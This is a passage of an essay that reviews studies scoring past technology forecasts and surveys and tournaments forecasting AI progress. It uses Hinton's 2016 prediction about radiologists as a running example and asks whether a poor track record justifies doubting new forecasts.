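The largest scoring effort began at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that worked for the US Department of Defense and later became part of Bryce. Its first two studies checked 310 and then 1,055 technology forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the results of the first of these studies. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

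The success rate in Fye and colleagues' collection was 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), a later study that scored its own collection. Fye and colleagues excluded the few forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. Forecasts based on numerical data did better than those based on judgment, but experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Hinton later said he had been wrong on timing but not direction, which is the kind of mistake this finding would lead one to expect from an expert.

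A third study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work and chose the documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and reports by the United Nations and NASA. Sixteen documents yielded 769 forecasts, and Bryce's researchers could determine the outcomes of 435. Of these, 152 (35 percent) succeeded. For *The Year 2000*, 12 of 32 forecasts succeeded, a slightly lower rate than Albright's panel had found.

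Forecasts about population succeeded 41 percent of the time, those about technology 37 percent, and those about the economy less than 20 percent. Forecasters who extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, those who used models 38 percent, those who wrote scenarios 30 percent, and experts who gave their opinions 16 percent.

That last figure is a poor guide to experts in general, because nearly all of those forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation report published in 1964. The difference between methods could instead be due to differences between the documents the forecasts came from. Mullins's results also contradict the earlier finding about experts. Only a third of the events experts predicted had happened by the time of the study, whether or not they happened when predicted. This was the lowest share among the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts.

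Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no decline with distance. Forecasts of ten years succeeded 34 percent of the time, those of 11 to 20 years 33 percent, and longer ones 36 percent. But the 30 percent rule makes longer forecasts easier, because the window widens with the horizon. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed if the event were certain to happen at some time in a 59-year period. The chance is

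(1 + 2 × 0.3 × horizon) ÷ 59

For a ten-year forecast, the window covers seven years, and a guess has a 12 percent chance of falling within it. For a 30-year forecast, the window covers 19 years and the chance is 32 percent. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those of more than 20 years did about the same as guessing. These percentages overstate how well guessing would do, since many of the predicted events never happened, but forecasts still became less precise at longer ranges even though their success rate stayed flat.

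Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, which averages 21 percent across all horizons. The evidence does not support this for experts, who scored 17 percent after Mullins removed a few extreme cases. The statistical test could show only whether a method was worse than guessing, so it could not show that any method was better.

### Early and late errors

*Futurism's Track Record* is a forum post by someone who tracked down many old predictions. It describes futurists as fairly good at judging what will become feasible, often too early with their dates, and poor at predicting social consequences.

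A likely cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. In an experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, most students finished their theses later than they had predicted. The usual explanation is that people imagine the steps of their plan and ignore how earlier plans went.

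Fye and colleagues found that forecasters named dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late, and so did Mullins. If the planning fallacy were the main cause of errors in technology forecasts, most of the wrong dates would be too early.

That finding covers only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, because an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Some of the other 187 could not have been early or late, such as a forecast that the economy would grow at a certain rate for a decade. But a forecast of a new machine that still does not exist was too early. Such forecasts are left out, so the published result probably understates how optimistic the full set was.

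Mullins also removed 12 forecasts with very large errors. In nine of them, the event had happened decades before the predicted date, sometimes before anyone made the forecast. In 1964, for example, the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The experts surely knew about the bazooka, so Mullins suspects that the researchers misunderstood the forecast.

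The planning fallacy, which is optimism about one's own plans, fits the robotaxi companies better than it fits Hinton. Elon Musk and Waymo were predicting the progress of their own projects, as the students were with their theses. Hinton was predicting the work of many other people in hospitals, software companies and regulatory agencies.

### Readiness and adoption

Researchers also have to decide when a technology forecast has come true. Under the readiness criterion, a forecast is right if the technology exists and works by the predicted date. Under the adoption criterion, it is right only if people are using the technology to the extent predicted. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. Engineers had built some by 2010, so a forecast that they would exist by then was right, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong.

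Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, used the readiness criterion. They collected descriptions of warfare in 2020 that were published between 1991 and 2000. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a defense analyst's book, papers from an Army planning project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. From these they drew 81 statements, for example that a robotic ground vehicle would work as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A statement was entirely true if, in any country, engineers had built and tested such a system, a company offered it for sale, or someone was using it, even experimentally.

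The scientists gave the forecasts an average score of 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other ways of handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. This matches Albright's result for computers, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Software that reads scans belongs to the more predictable group.

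Kott and Perconti defend the readiness criterion by arguing that an army may not buy a working weapon until it needs one, so adoption depends on politics as well as engineering. This is a good reason for research managers to prefer the criterion, but a radiology student choosing a career needs a forecast of adoption.

Several features of the study probably raised the score. Kott and Perconti discarded statements that were too vague to judge. Some of the forecasters knew which weapons the military was already developing, and their ideas may have influenced what it paid for. But contradictions between forecasts made a perfect average impossible. One forecaster wrote that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft.

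In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) applied a demanding form of the adoption criterion to the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors had said they expected each pick to have a "profound impact on the economy" and on everyday life before long. Funk interpreted this as a claim about market size and searched for each technology's worldwide sales in about 2015.

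Four of the 40 had sales above $10 billion: data mining, biometrics, distributed storage and power grid control. That is 10 percent. A later passage in the paper gives 2.5 percent, which is the share with sales above $100 billion. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. Funk excluded seven, including "universal translation" and "Bayesian machine learning", because the terms were too broad for market researchers to measure.

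Funk's explanation is that the editors relied on university scientists, who recommended the subjects they were studying. Picks such as metabolomics and T-rays sound like research fields. The technologies that made a lot of money were products, which became affordable as chips and internet connections improved.

The same 40 picks would have scored much better under Kott and Perconti's readiness criterion. Nineteen had markets of at least $100 million, so companies were selling them. By that criterion, at least 48 percent of the picks were right, nearly five times the share that passed Funk's test. Many of the picks with smaller markets must also have been on sale.

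### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way, by the 1970s | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000, listed in 1967 | Average rating by eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 forecasts of technology | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
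| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more in six fields | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Funk | 40 magazine picks, 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion in about 2015 | 10% |

Funk compares the magazine unfavorably with Kahn and Wiener, who were right more than 40 percent of the time. The comparison is unfair because the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast only had to happen, while the magazine's picks had to earn $10 billion a year.

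The studies also treated early arrivals differently. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if the technology worked by 2020, however early it arrived. Under Mullins's 30 percent rule, a forecast fails if the technology arrives too soon. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so the technology would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as right, but Mullins would not.

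For forecasts of more than ten years, Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 14 percent and Mullins found 35 percent, though both used the same scoring rule. Subject matter explains little of the difference, because Mullins's technology forecasts alone succeeded 37 percent of the time. The most likely reason is the choice of documents. Open Philanthropy picked the documents for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigor, and some of the forecasts in them were safe, such as one that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. Nobody scored the forecasts for difficulty, so predictions of what everyone already expected could raise the success rate.

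The score of a vague forecast depends on the scorer's judgment. Bryce's researchers rated how much interpretation each forecast required, and 41 percent required a moderate amount or a lot. Some predictions about city populations, for example, did not say whether they included the suburbs. Scorers can also be generous. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* describes an article in which Paul Crabtree judged about 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* to be "at least partly right". A scale that gave no credit for partly right predictions would produce a lower score for the book.

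Most of these studies also leave out the important technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, since an army can lose a war to a weapon nobody predicted. Funk looked for such omissions and found eight technologies, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking, that took off after 2003 and passed $10 billion in sales by 2015. The magazine therefore picked at most a third (four of twelve) of the technologies that Funk found above $10 billion. The true share, which doctors would call the list's sensitivity, is probably lower, because Funk did not claim to have found every omission.

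The date of scoring also matters, as it did for Simon and Newell's chess forecast. In 2001 the magazine picked natural language processing, the use of software to handle human language. Funk put its 2015 market at between $1 billion and $5 billion and counted it as a miss. Chatbots are a form of natural language processing, and the companies that make them now earn far more than $10 billion a year. A new count would rank it among the magazine's best picks. "Universal translation", which Funk dropped as too vague, would also look better now that phones can translate conversations.

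Funk argues that a forecast that takes longer than 10 or 15 years to come true is useless to most people deciding what to fund or study. That is a reasonable defense of the 2015 cutoff, but the 10 percent therefore measures how soon the picks succeeded more than whether the editors had identified important technologies. Because there are so many ways to get a different number, Open Philanthropy understandably found the results of the Mullins study "difficult to learn from".

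### Favorable and harsh scorings of futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. Critics replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame came from their stories and did not depend on having predicted correctly. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and ignored the fiction.

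Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that, among predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. These figures leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If those count as failures, the shares fall to 35, 40 and 28 percent.

All three did better at predicting what technology would be able to do, with 73, 51 and 41 percent right. The gap is largest for Asimov, who got 11 of 15 such predictions right but only 12 of 37 about the economy or culture. Wise likewise found that people predict inventions better than their effects. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it went beyond what people expected at the time. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, and Heinlein only 1 of 17.

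Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. He accepts that old forecasters were overconfident, but disputes the claim that they could not make interesting predictions with a fair chance of coming true. This fits Kahn and Wiener, whose 45 percent success rate would look respectable if they had claimed 50 percent.

Arb's judgments are open to dispute. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each undated one the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and people reached space twelve years later. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's essay objected that Arb had marked this prediction incorrect. Gavin Leech, one of Arb's researchers, writes that he often smirked at a claim and then realized it had come true under a different name. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big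 Three Report* describes a small test in which a language model scored Asimov's predictions on Arb's scale. The model gave the same score as Arb for seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and was generally harsher.

The programmer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy among well-known futurists. Luu took names from a Wikipedia list and scored those whose predictions were clear and old enough to judge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

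Scorers have reached very different success rates for Kurzweil's predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis claimed that 115 of 147 were correct and another 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86 percent. Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got 7 percent. Karnofsky cites two other evaluations with results between these. One found that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, and the other found almost three times as many false as true among his predictions for 2019.

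Luu argues that bad forecasters fail because they apply one big idea to every subject and never study their own mistakes. Kurzweil's idea was that progress accelerates in nearly every field. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. It actually rose by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and more slowly still in the longest-lived groups. By 2016 he had moved his date for reaching more than a year every year to 2029.

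This is compatible with Albright's advice to look for steady trends. Kahn and Wiener were helped by a trend in computing costs that anyone could measure in 1967, and they applied it to computers. Kurzweil rounded up a weaker trend and assumed it would accelerate. Hinton's 2016 argument resembled both. Image recognition was measurably improving, but he extended that improvement to radiologists' jobs without a measured trend to support the step.

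Luu also found some good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right half the time, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who was right every time. But Luu chose them from memory as people with decent records, so their scores don't show how common good forecasters are. Caplan got his perfect record by making conservative predictions, mostly by taking the other side of bets that looked bad. This is a useful way to win money, but someone who always bets against change will miss every real transformation.

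### Hinton's forecast under these rules

Hinton spoke on October 27, 2016. The 30 percent rule allows a five-year forecast to be wrong by 18 months in either direction, so his five-year window ran from April 27, 2020 to April 27, 2023. A ten-year forecast can be wrong by three years in either direction, so his ten-year window runs from October 27, 2023 to October 27, 2029.

Hinton made no forecast about adoption, so the second row of the table scores the weakest adoption forecast that would have supported his advice. Partial credit follows Kott and Perconti's scale, on which a score of one quarter means "somewhat true".

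| Test | Five-year window, closed April 2023 | Ten-year window, open until October 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness: software reads scans better than radiologists | At most a quarter right | Between a quarter and half right so far |
| Adoption: hospitals use it in place of radiologists for most scans | Wrong | Wrong so far |

By April 2023 a program had outscored radiologists on a pneumonia benchmark, though it did worse on images from other hospitals. Oxipit also had a European certificate for software that reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Both fall far short of doing better than radiologists in general, so a quarter of a point is generous. RADAR's results on abdominal CT since then could earn up to half a point, though they come from a test and cover only one part of the body. Better software could still raise the ten-year score before the ten years are up.

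The adoption score is much less likely to change. For the forecast to succeed, hospitals would have to let software read most of their scans unattended within three years. Vara's certificate for clearly normal mammograms is a small step toward that.

Applied literally, Mullins's instructions end "within five years" at the five-year mark, with no extra time, so Hinton's first forecast failed on October 27, 2021. They also exclude any claim with a word such as "may", "could" or "perhaps", on the ground that it is not really a forecast. "It might be ten years" would almost certainly be excluded. Kott and Perconti deleted such qualifiers, so they would have read the same words as a plain claim that software would do better than radiologists by 2026, and given it part of a point.

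## Surveys and forecasting contests about AI

Hinton expected software to replace radiologists much sooner than it could. Forecasts of human-level AI published before 1980 were also too early, but forecasts made since 2022 of AI's test scores and revenue have mostly been too low.

### Dated predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, drew on 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The experts disagreed considerably. The most common prediction, from experts and laypeople alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and people made it in every period. Simon's 1960 forecast of twenty years is typical.

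The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is suspicious because the predicted wait should shrink as the date approaches. Someone with good grounds in 1970 for expecting AI in 1990 would have said five years if asked in 1985. If people keep saying about twenty, the number probably does not come from evidence about progress. Forecasters may choose twenty years because it is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough off that nobody will hold them to it.

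Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, because of a mistake in how they built and read a spreadsheet, that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016) identified the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and they agreed. The correction removes this evidence that experts predict no better than others, but it does not show that they predict better.

The sample of public predictions is also lopsided. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists about human-level AI, and most thought it would not arrive by 2014. He polled about ten times as many people as made the known public predictions from before 1980, but the database counts his poll as one prediction. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who think it is decades away, so some of the over-optimism in the early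 record comes from who chose to publish.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, avoids part of this problem by sending its survey to people who have published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have ever made a forecast. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round, from 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey whose main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider "feasibility, not adoption", so their answers are forecasts of capability. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. The paper fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averages the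 curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent.

A separate group of respondents estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
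| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved in six years, then came forward by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some researchers had pushed the date back only a few years before progress sped up. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when another team questioned some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined forecast had slipped from 2062 to 2076.

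These dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when the chance would reach 10, 50 or 90 percent, and asked the other half what the chance would be by fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. In 2023 the first group gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, while the second gave them an even chance within 34. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so the researchers weighted the two equally, and the 2047 date depends partly on that choice.

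### Why tasks and occupations gave different dates

The gap of about seventy years between the last two columns is odd, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but offered several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or answered about adoption despite instructions not to.

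If the last explanation is right, many AI researchers expect AI to change workplaces much more slowly than it advances in the laboratory. Hinton's 2016 remark did not distinguish between the two, but his colleagues seem to have done so when they were surveyed about jobs separately.

Respondents were also asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often chose computing and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. They may be right, but AI researchers know their own work best, and a job looks harder to automate to someone who knows what it involves. Hinton, by contrast, was predicting the end of a profession that was not his own.

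In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers to the two questions and got a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year range is a fairer summary of what researchers believe than any single date, but it is little help to a student choosing a career.

Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues invited in 2023 took part, which could skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to prevent this, and found no sign of a large bias where they checked. They also point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

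### Milestones that came early and late

The surveys also ask about individual tasks, which are easier to score. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in under a year if it chose to. This makes it easier to prove that a forecast date was too late than too early, because a machine that does the task shows it is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab tried.

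AI could do several language and mathematics tasks well before forecasters expected. In 2016, survey respondents expected software to write a good high-school essay by about 2026. In mid-2022, respondents still expected this to take years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and ChatGPT came out that November.

Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. In October 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. The median from the 2024 round was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd, a writer on AI who had been more bullish than most, had put the chance of this by the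 end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than forecast. In 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in about six years. No robot could do so by 2022, and in 2023 respondents still expected it to happen in the future. They thought a robot able to wire a new house was 17 years away. One missed date proves little, but it fits the experience with driverless cars.

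The same survey gives a reason to distrust the headline dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for machines doing everything moved thirteen years earlier. Respondents seem to have changed their minds about AI in general much more than about the specific tasks it would have to do.

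### The 2022 tournament

Researchers who answer surveys have no special record as forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Superforecasters are people who did best in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants mainly forecast the risk of catastrophe by 2100, but they also forecast several results that would be known within three years.

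The institute scored these in September 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
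| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Google DeepMind's program scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for gold. The superforecasters had put the chance of that at about 2%.

The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise, to which the superforecasters had given roughly a one in ten chance. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but that figure would be right only if the results were independent.

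You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* uses the superforecasters' average to argue for replacing bold assertions with probabilities. That would have been good advice for Hinton in 2016, but the superforecasters' probabilities were less accurate than the experts'.

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and AI researchers underestimated it even more. Across all subjects in the tournament, neither group was clearly more accurate.

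The participants were too optimistic about heavy industry. They overestimated how far the price of green hydrogen would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, both of which depend on building expensive plants and finding someone to pay for them. The same people underestimated progress in software, so their errors probably had more to do with the subject than with temperament.

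### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

On October 24, 2026, Todd published a review of 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only company leaders had overestimated it, and not by much. Events they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping the full range of views about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so many of the errors in the review are Todd's.

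| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

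Todd himself forecast that the leading AI companies' annualized revenue, their current rate of sales projected over a year, would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. That may turn out too high, so forecasters may not all have erred in the same direction.

One of Todd's explanations is that on many tests the odds of a correct answer grow at a fairly steady rate, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Suppose a program starts at 2 percent and its odds double every three months. It scores about 25 percent after a year and about 84 percent after two. Someone who saw only the first quarter's rise, from 2 to nearly 4 percent, and added two points each quarter would have forecast 18 percent after two years.

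Todd also hadn't known in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and had often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and forecasters who had seen it clearly did much better. A survey around the end of 2024 asked how models would score on several tests a year later. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent on FrontierMath before 2024 was over, beating the median forecast of respondents who answered before o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast after adjusting for o3 was 40 percent, and that the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for software engineering and computer use were also fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on which models scored 20 points above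 the median forecast.

This qualifies Todd's claim about "almost everyone". Forecasters as a group can be nearly right about a test score a year ahead when they have seen the latest results. The worst misses came from people who forecast further ahead or just before a jump in scores.

Todd's choice of forecasts also matters. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, and most of the forecasts in the review concern tests and revenue, which grew fast. By contrast, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, tracks the boldest public predictions it can find. By September it had settled five, and only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter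 than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. These predictions are an even less representative sample than Todd's, but they are the ones that most people hear.

Between these extremes is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a small group of forecasters, published in April 2025, in which AI overtakes its makers within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and later raised that to about 75 percent. Even these forecasters underestimated revenue. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

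METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of their scenario. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the lead is uncertain.

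METR also measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a task would take a person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest task a model could finish 80 percent of the time took a person 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected this to rise to between three and four hours by the end of the year. Todd estimates that AI had reached three hours in April. When a year's predicted progress happens within weeks, forecasters have almost no time to learn from one survey before answering the next.

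### Test scores and a profession

Hinton and the contestants made opposite errors, but he was forecasting what would happen to radiologists and they were forecasting test scores. A company can raise a test score by training a better model, without needing any customer, insurer or regulator to agree. Earlier scores are also on record, so a forecaster has a trend to extend.

AI revenue and the share of work done with AI's help both depend on adoption. Forecasters were too low on both, which shows that people can underestimate adoption as well as capability. But an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without anyone losing a job, and a hospital that buys software adds to the software company's revenue whether it keeps all its radiologists or dismisses them. Fast growth in AI revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

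Chatbots nearly caught up with specialists' accuracy on Radiology's Last Exam within about a year, while American hospitals still struggled to fill radiology posts. Even someone who forecast the scores accurately would have repeated Hinton's mistake by concluding from them that hospitals would need fewer radiologists.

The contests can't show how much of the difference comes from what was forecast and how much from who forecast it. Hinton was speaking on a stage and would not be scored, while the panelists were answering numbered questions. A fair comparison would have the same people forecast test scores and employment for the same date, and then score both forecasts.

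### Forecasts about jobs

Nobody seems to have collected and scored dated forecasts of AI's effect on employment. The closest thing is a remark in Todd's review that Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That was easy to get right, because "no large change" is nearly always the safe forecast over a year or two. Of the five settled cases in AI Forecast Ledger, only Hinton's is plainly about how many people a profession will need.

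Most published estimates of AI's effect on jobs, like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, can't be checked because they lack a date and a predicted headcount. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists many of them. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would replace 7 percent of US employment and assist another 63 percent, with 300 million full-time jobs exposed worldwide. Another estimate that spring said up to 49 percent of workers could have at least half their tasks done by AI.

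Forecasts about jobs would be hard to score even if they had dates, because a worker shortage like the one in radiology can hide AI's effect on the workforce figures, which isn't a problem for forecasts of AI test scores.

Some better forecasts can be checked by 2030. Economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public have all given forecasts for the US economy in that year. The median forecast in every group combined substantial advances in AI with annual growth of 2.5 percent and only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, about what an aging population would cause anyway. Lifland and colleagues make a much bolder forecast for an earlier date. They think AI will probably be good enough in 2027 that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without its AI ones. This forecast is about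 capability, but like Hinton's it is expressed in terms of who would still have a job.

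## Whether a poor record is a reason to doubt new forecasts

People often answer forecasts that AI will soon eliminate large numbers of jobs by saying that Hinton predicted the same for radiologists. Their argument is that most forecasts of imminent transformation have failed, so the new one will probably fail too. Quiroz-Gutierrez offers a cautious version, that radiology may be a sign that warnings of AI job losses are oversold. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who says that people are drawn to scenarios of AI "wiping out things" and that this has not happened in radiology, though it might eventually.

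Someone who knows nothing else about a forecast should expect the usual result for forecasts like it, so a poor record is a sensible reason for initial doubt. How much doubt it justifies depends on how bad the record is, whether the new forecast resembles the old ones, and how much the evidence has changed.

### What past failures can show

The share of old forecasts that failed depends heavily on the scoring rule, and most rules count a forecast that comes true late as a failure. If radiologists became obsolete in 2030, a forecast that they would be obsolete by 2026 would fail under the 30 percent rule, because 2030 is after the October 2029 cutoff. A student who had ignored the forecast and entered medical school in 2016 would have practiced for three or four years by then. A failure rate of 86 percent therefore does not mean an 86 percent chance that the student's career is safe.

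A poor record is also not a reason to believe the opposite forecast. Wise found that old predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, and since 2022 forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue. If forecasters are unreliable, it makes sense to allow for a wider range of dates, including earlier ones.

Why earlier forecasts failed, and whether the same causes still apply, matters more than the poor record itself. Hinton's forecast was wrong about employment because reading scans filled only part of a radiologist's day, doctors ordered more scans, and hospitals needed a physician's signature to get paid. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that institutions absorb AI slowly, which would be a more general cause of such failures. Some of these causes are missing in other jobs. No law requires a person to write the first draft of a market report,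 and a company can stop hiring junior analysts without asking a regulator. Radiology's record is therefore a weaker guide to such jobs than to a field like pathology.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to. Any forecast belongs to many such sets, with different success rates, and no rule determines which to use. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century.

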